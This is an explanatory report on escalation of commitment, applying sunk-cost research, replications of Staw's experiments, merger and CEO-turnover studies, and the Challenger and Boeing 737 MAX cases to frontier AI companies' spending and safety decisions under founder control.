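# Escalation of commitment and founder control in frontier AI investment decisions

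## What decisions are at stake, and what would count as escalation?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action when the expected future gains do not justify it. Psychologists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, in laboratory experiments and in the histories of wars, public works and corporate projects. It is relevant to frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models or own a subsidiary that does) because they are making very large investments whose returns are still uncertain. At several of these companies, a body that ordinary shareholders cannot remove, or the founders themselves, make the final decisions.

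If the research applies to such companies, they will probably be slow to cut back when returns disappoint, and slow to hold back a model when tests suggest it is dangerous. But persistence may be the right decision, given what the companies know. A founder whom nobody can dismiss may also be freer than an ordinary chief executive to endure years of losses or to put safety ahead of sales.

### Three kinds of decision

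The largest sums go into buildings and machines. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) stresses that training and running AI models takes data centres, power infrastructure, cooling systems, network equipment and specialised chips. The usual measure of this spending is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, expect to spend up to $828 billion between them in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Not all of it is for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that most of its share will go to its cloud business.

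Companies have also promised large sums that they have not yet paid. Bloomberg counted $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. The companies report these figures differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres, so the total gives little more than an order of magnitude.

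How long a decision binds a company depends on what it buys. In remarks reproduced by Fitzgerald, Alphabet told analysts that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Some of the leases in Bloomberg's count run for 30 years. A company can therefore reconsider its choice of chips every few years, but a building or a long lease commits it through many generations of models.

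Companies also have to decide whether to continue a research programme or a product. Outsiders see less of these decisions, since a company can shrink a team without telling anyone. Meta has such a decision ahead of it with its AI system Muse. In comments that Fitzgerald also quotes, the company said that Muse currently needs a great deal of computing power. It expected to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year, enough to make it profitable once revenue has grown. If the improvement is only twofold, Meta will have to choose between paying for another year and giving up.

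Companies also decide how to respond to safety warnings, meaning evidence from tests, incidents, staff or outsiders that a model or practice may cause serious harm. A company that receives one can delay the model, release it to only a few customers, remove some of its abilities, withdraw it if it is already on sale, or carry on as planned. By that point the company has usually paid for the training, so holding the model back means losing future revenue and perhaps its place among competitors. Any harm may fall mostly on people with no stake in the company.

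### The forward-looking rule

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. An avoidable cost is the part of future spending that stopping now would save. In standard economics only the future counts, which gives a simple rule: continue only if the expected future benefit exceeds the avoidable future cost plus what the assets would earn elsewhere. In symbols, continue if

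B > C + A

where B is the expected future benefit of going on, C is the avoidable cost, and A is what the company would get by selling the assets or putting them to their best other use. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so that a one-in-four chance of $20 billion counts as $5 billion.

If the sunk cost is S, a company that continues ends up with B − C − S over the life of the project, and one that stops ends up with A − S. The sunk cost reduces both totals equally, so it cannot change which is larger.

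Two hypothetical firms, North and South, each have a half-built data centre. North has spent $9 billion and South $2 billion, perhaps because North bought its land and equipment when prices were at their peak. Both now face the same remaining costs and expected returns.

| $ billion | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | 9 | 2 |
| Further cost to finish | 4 | 4 |
| Sale value of the site today | 1 | 1 |
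| Expected worth when finished | 6 | 6 |
| Overall result if the firm finishes | −7 | 0 |
| Overall result if the firm sells now | −8 | −1 |

Both should finish, because the expected worth of $6 billion is more than the remaining cost and the forgone sale price, which total $5 billion. Finishing leaves each company $1 billion better off than selling, even though North loses heavily on its project overall and South only breaks even. If the expected worth falls to $4.5 billion, both should sell, because finishing would leave each half a billion dollars worse off. If South then sells but North finishes because it is unwilling to write off $9 billion, North has made the error that the research is about.

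The example assumes the two firms have identical futures, which real firms seldom do. A firm that has spent more has often built more, so it has less left to pay, and that is a good reason to continue. Past overruns are also evidence of what the remaining work will cost. The rule accounts for both through B and C, but the sum already spent is still not part of the rule.

It can be hard to say how much of the money spent on AI infrastructure is sunk. In *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026), Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argued that plenty of other buyers, including governments, would take any capacity the technology companies turned out not to need. On that view, A is high and much of the money is recoverable. But Thill was speaking in February 2026, during a shortage. If demand for AI fell everywhere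 at once, every owner would be trying to sell at the same time, and A would fall just when a company most wanted to get out. Conversely, some future spending may be unavoidable because the company has already signed the contracts.

### Why a loss is not enough

Researchers define escalation in slightly different ways. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, describe a tendency to increase commitment to an earlier choice when objective evidence suggests that continuing is unwise. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, treats escalation as another name for the sunk-cost fallacy and includes the motive in his definition, so the decision maker must be justifying further investment by what has already been invested. Kelly and Milkman's broader definition is more useful for studying companies because outsiders can sometimes tell that a decision was bad,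 but rarely whether pride, career worries, over-optimism or concern about wasted money led to it.

A large or losing investment does not by itself count as escalation, whichever definition one uses. North, for example, was right to finish a project that lost $7 billion.

The companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 gave mixed signals. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on capital investments than their operations brought in. Free cash flow counts the price of a data centre when the company pays for it, but the building may earn money for decades afterwards, so a sound investment and a hopeless one can look identical on this measure during construction. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes how Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day as investors worried about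 slower growth in search, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Despite the fall in the shares, the cloud growth was a fairly good sign of demand for data centres, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. However, Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) considers escalation alongside the mistake of abandoning a successful course too early, which anyone who treats every stubborn company as irrational will overlook. The paper's experiments show that to tell escalation from reasonable persistence, an observer needs to know the chance of losing at the time of the decision. Participants played a poker-like card game against a computer for real money, deciding card by card whether to put in more or drop out. The researchers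 could calculate the chance of losing from the cards on the table, so they could distinguish a bad bet from a good bet that happened to lose.

Nobody outside Meta or Amazon can do that calculation for a data centre, because it depends on the company's own estimates of demand, prices and running costs, which mostly stay private. Outsiders see the investments and, years later, the results.

Even someone who had the estimates might go wrong, because the estimates may be biased. Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, argues that the main bias in them is deliberate, because people who want approval understate the costs and overstate the benefits. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had put more weight on honest optimism. After long discussions, Flyvbjerg writes, the two agreed that both are at work, and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and the pressure rise. Much of his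 evidence comes from public infrastructure, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI data centres. If it does, a project could pass the forward-looking rule only because its sponsors distorted the figures.

The way companies pay for data centres makes matters worse. Columbia Business School's account of Van Nieuwerburgh's work describes a mixture of leases, layers of debt and off-balance-sheet entities. According to Fitzgerald, for instance, Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors own the rest, but Meta will pay to lease the facilities from 2028 and 2029.

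### A test in three parts

Outsiders can still sort cases if they set the bar high. A decision counts as escalation only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The company had clear negative feedback about the course of action.
2. The company had a real option to stop.
3. The company went on investing when forecasts made without regard to past spending would not have supported it.

The word "clear" addresses an old objection to the research. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, suggested that earlier experiments may have studied ambiguous situations rather than truly failing projects, and that the ambiguity might explain why participants put in more money. He gave 208 students an investment task and varied how ambiguous the feedback was. Students who saw the feedback as plainly negative stopped investing, while those who found it more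 ambiguous reinvested more.

In a later laboratory study, *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, people allocated money to market a software product. Some first received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and then everyone got bad news. Only the people with the ambiguous history raised their spending, and having a standard to judge by weakened the effect. Classroom and laboratory tasks differ greatly from boardroom decisions, but it seems reasonable to ask whether a company had said beforehand what would count as failure. Meta's tenfold target for Muse is such a standard. A fall in the share price is much weaker evidence, because investors may be reacting to something else.

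A company has a real option to stop if someone has the authority to stop and stopping would save something. A take-or-pay contract may leave little to save, because the buyer owes payment whether or not it uses the capacity. A company that fears a rival can still stop, but its forecast should include what it might lose to that rival by stopping.

The hardest thing to establish is what an unbiased forecast would have looked like. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulation in which spending continues past the point where benefits equal costs, even though nobody in the model makes a decision error. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) presents part of an updated version that could also simulate successful completion and withdrawal from a failing project. Overspending therefore does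 not prove that anyone reasoned badly. Outsiders can say only that the company persisted, unless they have a substitute for the missing forecast, such as estimates by analysts with no money in the project, the choices of a new chief executive who inherits it, or the price that a buyer with no history in it would pay to take it over.

The test also works for safety decisions. The warning is the feedback, delay or restriction is the option to stop, and the forecast has to show whether someone who had not paid for the training would release the model. Applying the test requires care about whose losses count. Suppose that a release would earn $3 billion, and that a warning gives a one-in-ten chance of an accident costing $40 billion, of which the company would pay $10 billion. The expected cost is $1 billion to the company and $4 billion to everyone, including the company. Leaving aside any benefit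 to users, the release has an expected gain of $2 billion for the company but an expected loss of $1 billion overall. Releasing the model on that basis would be a serious failing, but it would not be escalation, because past spending plays no part in the reasoning. Curing executives of the sunk-cost fallacy would therefore not prevent it.

### Who can order a stop

Whether a company has a real option to stop depends partly on who can insist on stopping. The board of directors, usually elected by the shareholders, appoints and dismisses the chief executive and oversees the largest investments. Executives run the business from day to day. Shareholders do not normally vote on whether to build a data centre. If they dislike the spending, their main remedies are to sell their shares or vote for different directors.

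Voting for different directors achieves little where there is a controlling shareholder, a person or group with enough votes to decide most shareholder matters alone. A shareholder can have control without owning most of the company under a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others with the same claim on profits. For example, in a company with 100 million shares, the founder might hold 10 million that carry ten votes each, while the public holds 90 million that carry one vote each. The founder would have a claim on only 10% of the profits but 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53%, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

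A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public benefit. Its directors therefore have a stronger legal basis than those of an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable model because it might hurt people outside the company. But a founder with enough votes can still choose the directors and control the company as easily as any other.

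## Do people put more money into failing projects?

Most of the evidence for escalation comes from experiments in which people read about an invented business decision, learn that it has gone badly and say what they would do next. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), Staw gave 240 business students a case about a fictitious company with falling profits and asked them to act as its financial executive.

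The company had a consumer products division and an industrial products division, and the students saw ten years of sales and earnings for each. About half of the students then chose which division should receive an extra $10 million for research and development. They could not split the money and had to explain their choice briefly in writing. The other students read that someone else had already made the choice.

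The scenario then moved ahead five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other lost even more money, and the rest learned the opposite. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked, with future earnings as the goal.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports averages for the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves. Students whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money (about $13.0 million), while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0% (about $9.2 million). Students who had inherited the choice put far less into a failing division, even though they saw the same accounts, so the financial figures cannot explain the difference. Staw attributed it to self-justification, arguing that people who abandon their own decision have to admit it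 was wrong, and that spending more lets them put that off.

However, the experiment does not show that anyone invested badly. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students had too little information to tell which division would earn more from the money, so a sensible person could have backed either. A struggling division might have had the most to gain from new research. The students with a successful division may have thought so, since they gave more than half of the $20 million to the failing one. The experiment therefore lacks the third part of the test for escalation, a forecast made without regard to past spending.

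### The sunk-cost effect

Staw varied who had made the first decision, while *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) mostly varied how much money had already gone into a project. In one scenario, students imagined running an airline that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that did the same thing and was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the funds. Of 60 other students who were asked about spending $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch, against the same rival, only 10 would have done it.

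That is a large gap, but sunk costs may not explain all of it. For $1 million, the first group would get the finished product of a $10 million programme, while the second would get whatever $1 million could develop. Arkes and Blumer noticed this problem and ran another version in which the new project cost $10 million. Again 10 out of 60 said yes. But now the people starting from scratch had to pay ten times as much for the plane as those finishing it. Each comparison therefore changes either the benefit or the avoidable cost, both of which matter under the forward-looking rule. Some of the students who wanted to finish may have thought that a nearly complete plane was worth another million.

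The same paper describes a field experiment that avoids this difficulty. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were charged, at random, the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. The researchers excluded six people who bought as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 for those with $2 off and 3.29 for those with $7 off. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The experiment measured real behaviour, but the evidence is fairly thin. Each group had fewer than 20 people, the early difference was significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one.

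In another of their scenarios, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Even so, 33 of the 61 chose the $100 trip. In a later version, the student had won a free trip and had to pick between the same two destinations, and 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. Nobody in that version had paid anything, so a sunk cost cannot explain their choice. Perhaps some students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what they had been told about their own tastes.

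### Why people might persist

If self-justification drives escalation, people should stick more firmly to their own choices than to inherited ones. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a simpler explanation in *Preference-based escalation*. People who chose which division to fund usually already preferred it, while some who inherited the choice would have chosen differently. The first group would therefore invest more on average even if nobody felt a need to defend a mistake.

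How people treat new information does not show whether they invest more in order to justify themselves. Schultze (2012) found that participants who had started a failing course of action interpreted the information they had in its favour, though they did not seek out favourable information. This interpretation partly explained why they invested more. Someone protecting their pride might behave this way, but so might someone who sincerely preferred the option. *Framing and self-responsibility modulate brain activities in decision escalation* reports that responsible participants had a higher average escalation score than those who were not responsible under positive framing (0.98 against 0.74), but a somewhat lower one under negative framing (0.64 against 0.81). It is hard to see why a change of wording would remove a need for self-justification.

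*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, concluded that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that escalation can occur without them.

A second possible cause is that people take more risks after a loss. Arkes and Blumer base this explanation on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. According to the theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss, or the pleasure of a gain, equals the square root of the amount in millions of dollars. A manager who is $9 million down can stop and feel a pain of 3, or accept a bet with an even chance of winning back the $9 million or losing another $16 million. The bet leaves her with a total loss of either nothing or $25 million, so the expected pain is half of 5, or 2.5. She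 prefers the bet, even though it loses $3.5 million on average. A manager with no earlier loss would refuse the same bet, because it offers an even chance of a pleasure of 3 or a pain of 4.

This explanation works only if the manager keeps measuring gains and losses from the start of the project. A successor who measures them from the day she arrives would turn the bet down. Risk-seeking could therefore produce the same difference between original and inherited decisions that Staw attributed to self-justification.

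Aversion to waste is easier to isolate. In one scenario from Arkes and Blumer, a student has two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and must eat one and throw the other away. Most of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only two would eat the $3 one. The choice involves no gamble and no failing decision to defend, so neither risk-seeking nor self-justification explains the preference for the $5 dinner well. In another scenario, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's superior press for $10,000. About 77% of students would buy it if the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53% if it had just spent that amount on a press of its own.

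Recent work broadly supports the idea that the desire to avoid waste plays a role. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman) repeated three experiments that Arkes published in 1996, using 659 online participants, and reproduced the results of two. It also asked participants for their reasons, and in one of those two scenarios they rated minimising waste as the most important.

People may also want to finish a project because it is nearly complete. The radar-proof plane experiment cannot separate this from the effect of past spending, because the group that had spent $10 million also had a project that was 90% complete. An experimenter would have to vary the two independently, for example with a project that has spent most of its budget but is only half built.

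Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, proposed that people also continue failing projects because, after bad news, they want to take action of any kind. They adapted the plane scenario so that the project was half finished and had used half of its $10 million budget. Some participants were told that the project would close unless they authorised more money, and others that it would continue unless they stopped it. In the first experiment, with 82 students, average willingness to continue was 57 out of 100 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping did.

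Across four experiments the difference was d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53), where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The wording therefore shifted people's answers by a little over a third of that spread. This is the effect of the wording, not the size of escalation itself. In two of the experiments, Feldman and Wong also tried a neutral wording closer to the original, and willingness to continue was much nearer to the level in the "act to stop" version. An urge to act therefore probably explains little of what Arkes and Blumer found. It may still matter in companies, where some programmes need new approval every year and others continue until somebody cancels them.

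### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition that had produced Staw's strongest effect, in which participants were responsible for an earlier investment that had gone badly. Their 96 participants gave the failing division only 46% of the money on average.

Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons with 365 people. They obtained the original case materials from Staw but changed the subject from research to advertising or product design and, in some versions, the five years of results to quarterly figures. All participants had made the first choice themselves. The table shows the share of the $20 million they gave to the division they had originally chosen.

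| Experiment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw: research and development | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, annual figures, MBA students | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, annual figures, undergraduates | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, quarterly figures, undergraduates | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, annual figures, New Zealand undergraduates | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, quarterly figures, New Zealand undergraduates | 58.1% | 54.2% |
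| Product design, annual figures | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarterly figures | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, people gave slightly or clearly more money after good results, and the two exceptions were small enough to be due to chance. The change of subject might explain some of this, because a manager can reasonably expect research to lose money for years before it pays off but would expect advertising to work sooner. This explanation is less convincing for product design, which also takes time but showed no escalation either.

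*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) kept the original subject and included people who had inherited the first choice. Its 365 Polish-speaking participants (by coincidence, the same number) gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83). There was also no sign of escalation, which would have appeared as extra money for a failing division from the people who had chosen it (p = 0.70). A high p-value means that chance alone could easily produce a difference of the observed size. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, but an effect that appears in only one of four groups is harder to detect than a general difference.

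The replication also left out the written justification that Staw had required from students responsible for the first choice. Białek and colleagues dropped it because the theory did not mention it and because writing reasons down might improve people's memory of the case. The omission could matter if explaining a choice is what commits a person to it. But Armstrong and colleagues kept the written explanation and still found no escalation, so the omission is unlikely to fully explain the replication's result.

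Other recent attempts have given Staw more support. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) rebuilt the experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the first investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025) found partial support for Staw's claims about personal responsibility. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

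The failures are still surprising given how many published papers report escalation. In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues statistically pooled much of that work in a meta-analysis. But pooling cannot correct for unpublished experiments, and if journals preferred positive results, the averages will be too high. A few large preregistered experiments may be more informative than many small ones.

### When the stakes are real

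Hypothetical scenarios may also exaggerate the effect. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral that tested the same people in two ways. Participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in traditional hypothetical scenarios, but when a task measured their actual behaviour, they were less inclined to continue after a larger investment. Differences between participants cannot explain this result, so it raises doubts about using questionnaires to predict behaviour.

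Results for investments of effort are also mixed. Cunha and Caldieraro (2009), in *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, reported a sunk-cost effect, but Otto failed to reproduce it in three attempts. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the behavioural evidence in general as limited and inconsistent.

The effect sometimes persists when the stakes are real, though, as it did with the theatre-goers, who had spent their own money. Białek and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of penny auctions as evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy outside the laboratory. In these auctions, every bidder has to pay their last bid, but only the highest bidder gets the product.

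In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) also gave Staw's test to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the model had made the first funding choice itself, it gave the chosen division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million after bad results, compared with $14.41 million after good ones. But when the prompt cast it as an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, and whose stock options depended on it, the model gave that division 69% of the money. This is a doubtful example of the sunk-cost fallacy, because the prompt gave the character selfish reasons to keep funding the division.

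### From students to chief executives

Armstrong and colleagues' exercise took about 15 minutes. A chief executive deciding whether to extend a data-centre programme has months, a finance department and much better information. Other people usually have to agree to the decision too, and some of them may have opposed the programme from the start. All of this should make a simple mistake about sunk costs less likely.

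Expertise may help less than expected. When Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to another 181 students, about a third chose the more expensive trip, and those who had studied economics were just as likely to do so. Familiarity with the decision might be more useful. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested people from a single organisation on a decision about selling expenses and found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Barton et al. suspected this was because the participants knew that kind of decision well.

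On the other hand, an executive who admits failure may lose a bonus, a reputation or a job, while a student loses nothing by writing off an imaginary division. The radar-proof plane scenario is weak evidence that personal involvement matters. 85% of students would finish the plane when they imagined being the company's president, but only 64% would when they were advising on someone else's company. The two ski-trip scenarios showed no such difference, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion.

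The best-supported finding is that many people treat past spending as a reason to continue when they read about a hypothetical choice, partly because stopping seems wasteful. It is much less certain that they do the same when the consequences are real, or that they invest more after bad news than after good news. The experiments are an even weaker guide to safety decisions, because the bad news in them was about profits or competitors, never about danger to other people. Someone who dismisses poor financial results might take a warning of serious harm much more seriously.

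The most relevant finding for founder-controlled companies is the effect of personal responsibility. A founder who launched a programme and is still in charge when it disappoints is like Staw's responsible students, while a newly appointed chief executive is like the students who inherited the choice. If the effect were reliable, replacing the leader would by itself make it easier to cut back. Because the replications are mixed, the experiments give only weak grounds for expecting this.

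## Do companies keep going after bad results and safety warnings?

Outsiders rarely learn why a company kept a failing business, and the amount it spent is weak evidence of the reason. Companies usually pay more for businesses they expect more from, so a firm that keeps an expensive acquisition may still believe in it. To isolate the effect of past spending, a researcher needs cases where the price changed after the company committed to the deal, for reasons unrelated to the business it was buying.

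### Acquisitions that became dearer by chance

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies price changes in American mergers in which the buyer pays with its own shares. In many of these deals, the buyer promises a fixed number of shares, and the merger closes about three and a half months later. If a buyer promises two million shares when they trade at $50, the price is $100 million. If a rising stock market then lifts the shares to $55, the buyer pays $110 million for the same business. Guenzel used only the part of each change that came from the market as a whole, because news about the merger might have moved the buyer's own shares.

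He collected the terms of 279 acquisitions that the buyers later sold and compared them with similar acquisitions that the buyers kept. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these chance price changes reduced the rate at which companies later sold the business by 8% to 9% in relative terms. If 100 out of 1,000 owners would otherwise have sold in a given year, about 91 or 92 would sell after the price increase.

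A rising market might affect a buyer's plans in other ways, so Guenzel also looked at market movements just after completion, when the price could no longer change. Neither these movements nor those during the waiting period in deals with a fixed dollar price predicted later sales. A shortage of money does not explain the result either, because the buyer gave up the same slice of its own company whatever the market did, and a rise in the share price took no cash from it. Executives who gave weight to the higher price were reacting to a loss largely on paper, which may influence decisions less than billions of dollars paid in cash.

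The effect was stronger when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. Among businesses that companies eventually sold, the same price increase reduced the rate of sale by 13% under that chief executive and by 7% under a successor, though the second figure was barely statistically significant. This is better evidence than the student experiments that personal involvement matters, but the smaller estimate for successors does not show that a new leader avoids the problem.

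It is hard to say whether the largest AI spenders are more or less prone to the effect than the average company. Guenzel estimated a 13% reduction at companies with easy access to finance and 6% at those short of it, which suggests that having plenty of money makes it easier to persist with a mistake. But the reduction was 16.1% among the smallest quarter of companies and 8.2% among the largest. He used size as a rough measure of the chief executive's sophistication, and some of the samples were small.

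The estimated delays were also fairly short. Among sold businesses whose price had risen by chance, the increase delayed the sale by an average of 87 days, with a median of 38. A delay of that length is minor in a building programme that lasts for years, but it could do serious harm if a company were deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous product.

Guenzel could not establish how much the delays cost because he lacked detailed forecasts for the businesses. The companies' shares underperformed their industries by 3.9% on average during the estimated delay, but poor performance may have prompted the eventual sale. The study also concerns decisions about keeping businesses already bought. A company that keeps a business too long may not have put more money into it, whereas a company extending a failing data-centre programme would be spending more.

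### What successors do with old investments

If leaders protect their own past decisions, companies should sell more failing businesses around the time a new leader arrives. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, found this pattern for recent acquisitions. Around a change of management, companies were more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had apparently retired at 65 or had resigned, so boards dismissing chief executives to change strategy are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

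That study included only 10 acquisitions that companies sold after a change of chief executive, according to Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013). Their paper, *CEO Investment Cycles*, covered 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 companies between 1980 and 2009. In the year after a change, 21.2% of companies sold assets or discontinued operations, compared with 13.7% by the new chief executive's eighth year. The share also fell, from 27% to 13%, after departures that the researchers attributed to death, illness or retirement, so the pattern does not depend on companies being in trouble when the leader changes.

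The extra disposals came from business lines that the predecessor had set up and that were in the worst-performing tenth. New chief executives who had belonged to the old management team sold fewer of their predecessors' poor acquisitions. So did those at companies where the old team kept a strong presence on the board.

The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, but these results do not show that sunk costs cause it. The previous chief executive may have enjoyed running a larger company, or feared that a sale would look like admitting a mistake. Pan and colleagues favour explanations of this kind. They also found that as a chief executive's tenure and influence over the board grew, companies invested more and investors responded less favourably to acquisitions. A leader can therefore overinvest without considering past spending.

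Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They tracked provisions, which are money set aside for loans that may go bad, and write-offs, which are loans the bank no longer expects to be repaid. Departures of senior executives predicted both, but neither predicted departures. This counts against the simplest alternative to escalation, that bad loans were driving the executives out. It does not show that the new executives judged the loans better, because new executives can blame early losses on their predecessors, and heavy provisions early on make later profits look better.

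Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, examined this possibility using 79 retirements at government-owned banks in India. The chief executives had to leave at a fixed age, so a bank's performance could not have determined when they left. Provisions rose by 8.5% relative to income in the new chief executive's first quarter, and the volume of loans fell by about 7% during the transition year. The larger provisions helped predict future bad loans, which suggests they were not merely an accounting trick.

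But the banks' shares lost 1.7% over the three days around the newcomers' first results, after adjusting for normal movements. Earlier research had found that investors welcome honesty about bad loans, so Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the newcomers were mainly protecting themselves from risks they did not yet understand. The shares could also have fallen because investors had underestimated the bad loans, so the newcomers may still have been reporting them honestly.

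Either way, a successor who cuts more than the predecessor did may be cutting too much. A new chief executive's choices could stand in for an unbiased forecast, but they can also be biased. Guenzel largely avoids this problem by comparing how executives treated acquisitions after different chance price changes, rather than assuming that successors are right.

### When the warning is about danger

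Safety decisions differ from these investment decisions in that much of the harm falls on outsiders, the evidence usually concerns a risk of harm, and the project may be doing well commercially when the warning arrives. Two accidents illustrate how much these differences can matter.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA against launching because the cold would make the seals less flexible. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after conferring privately.

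The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decision to launch had been taking shape for years, though it looks like a single bad decision made under pressure. The original design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When a shuttle returned with a damaged seal in 1981, engineers investigated, decided that the damage was within a safe margin and accepted the risk. They reached similar conclusions after later flights, some with worse damage, and took each safe return as a reason to think such damage was acceptable.

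Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. She emphasised that the people involved mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Past spending plays little part in this explanation. A manager who escalates sees bad news and continues anyway, whereas at NASA the definition of bad news gradually changed. An insider might therefore deny that there had been clear negative feedback, the first condition for escalation, while an outsider applying the original design standard could see plenty of it.

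People tend to interpret evidence in favour of their own failing choices, which partly parallels how companies may respond to bad results and safety warnings. Schultze and colleagues suggest that this bias may be hard to avoid even when people try to be open-minded. If so, asking a project team to collect more safety data may not help much when the same team interprets it.

The shuttle's record also shows how easily people can misread probabilistic evidence. If each launch had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, NASA would have had about a 38% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. In the discussion before the launch, participants considered the temperatures of flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also considered the flights without damage.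 Seals were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

NASA was a public agency working with a contractor, so it had different incentives from a company selling a product. Boeing, which had no controlling founder, is a closer comparison. It launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. The plane's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to a congressional investigation completed in 2020.

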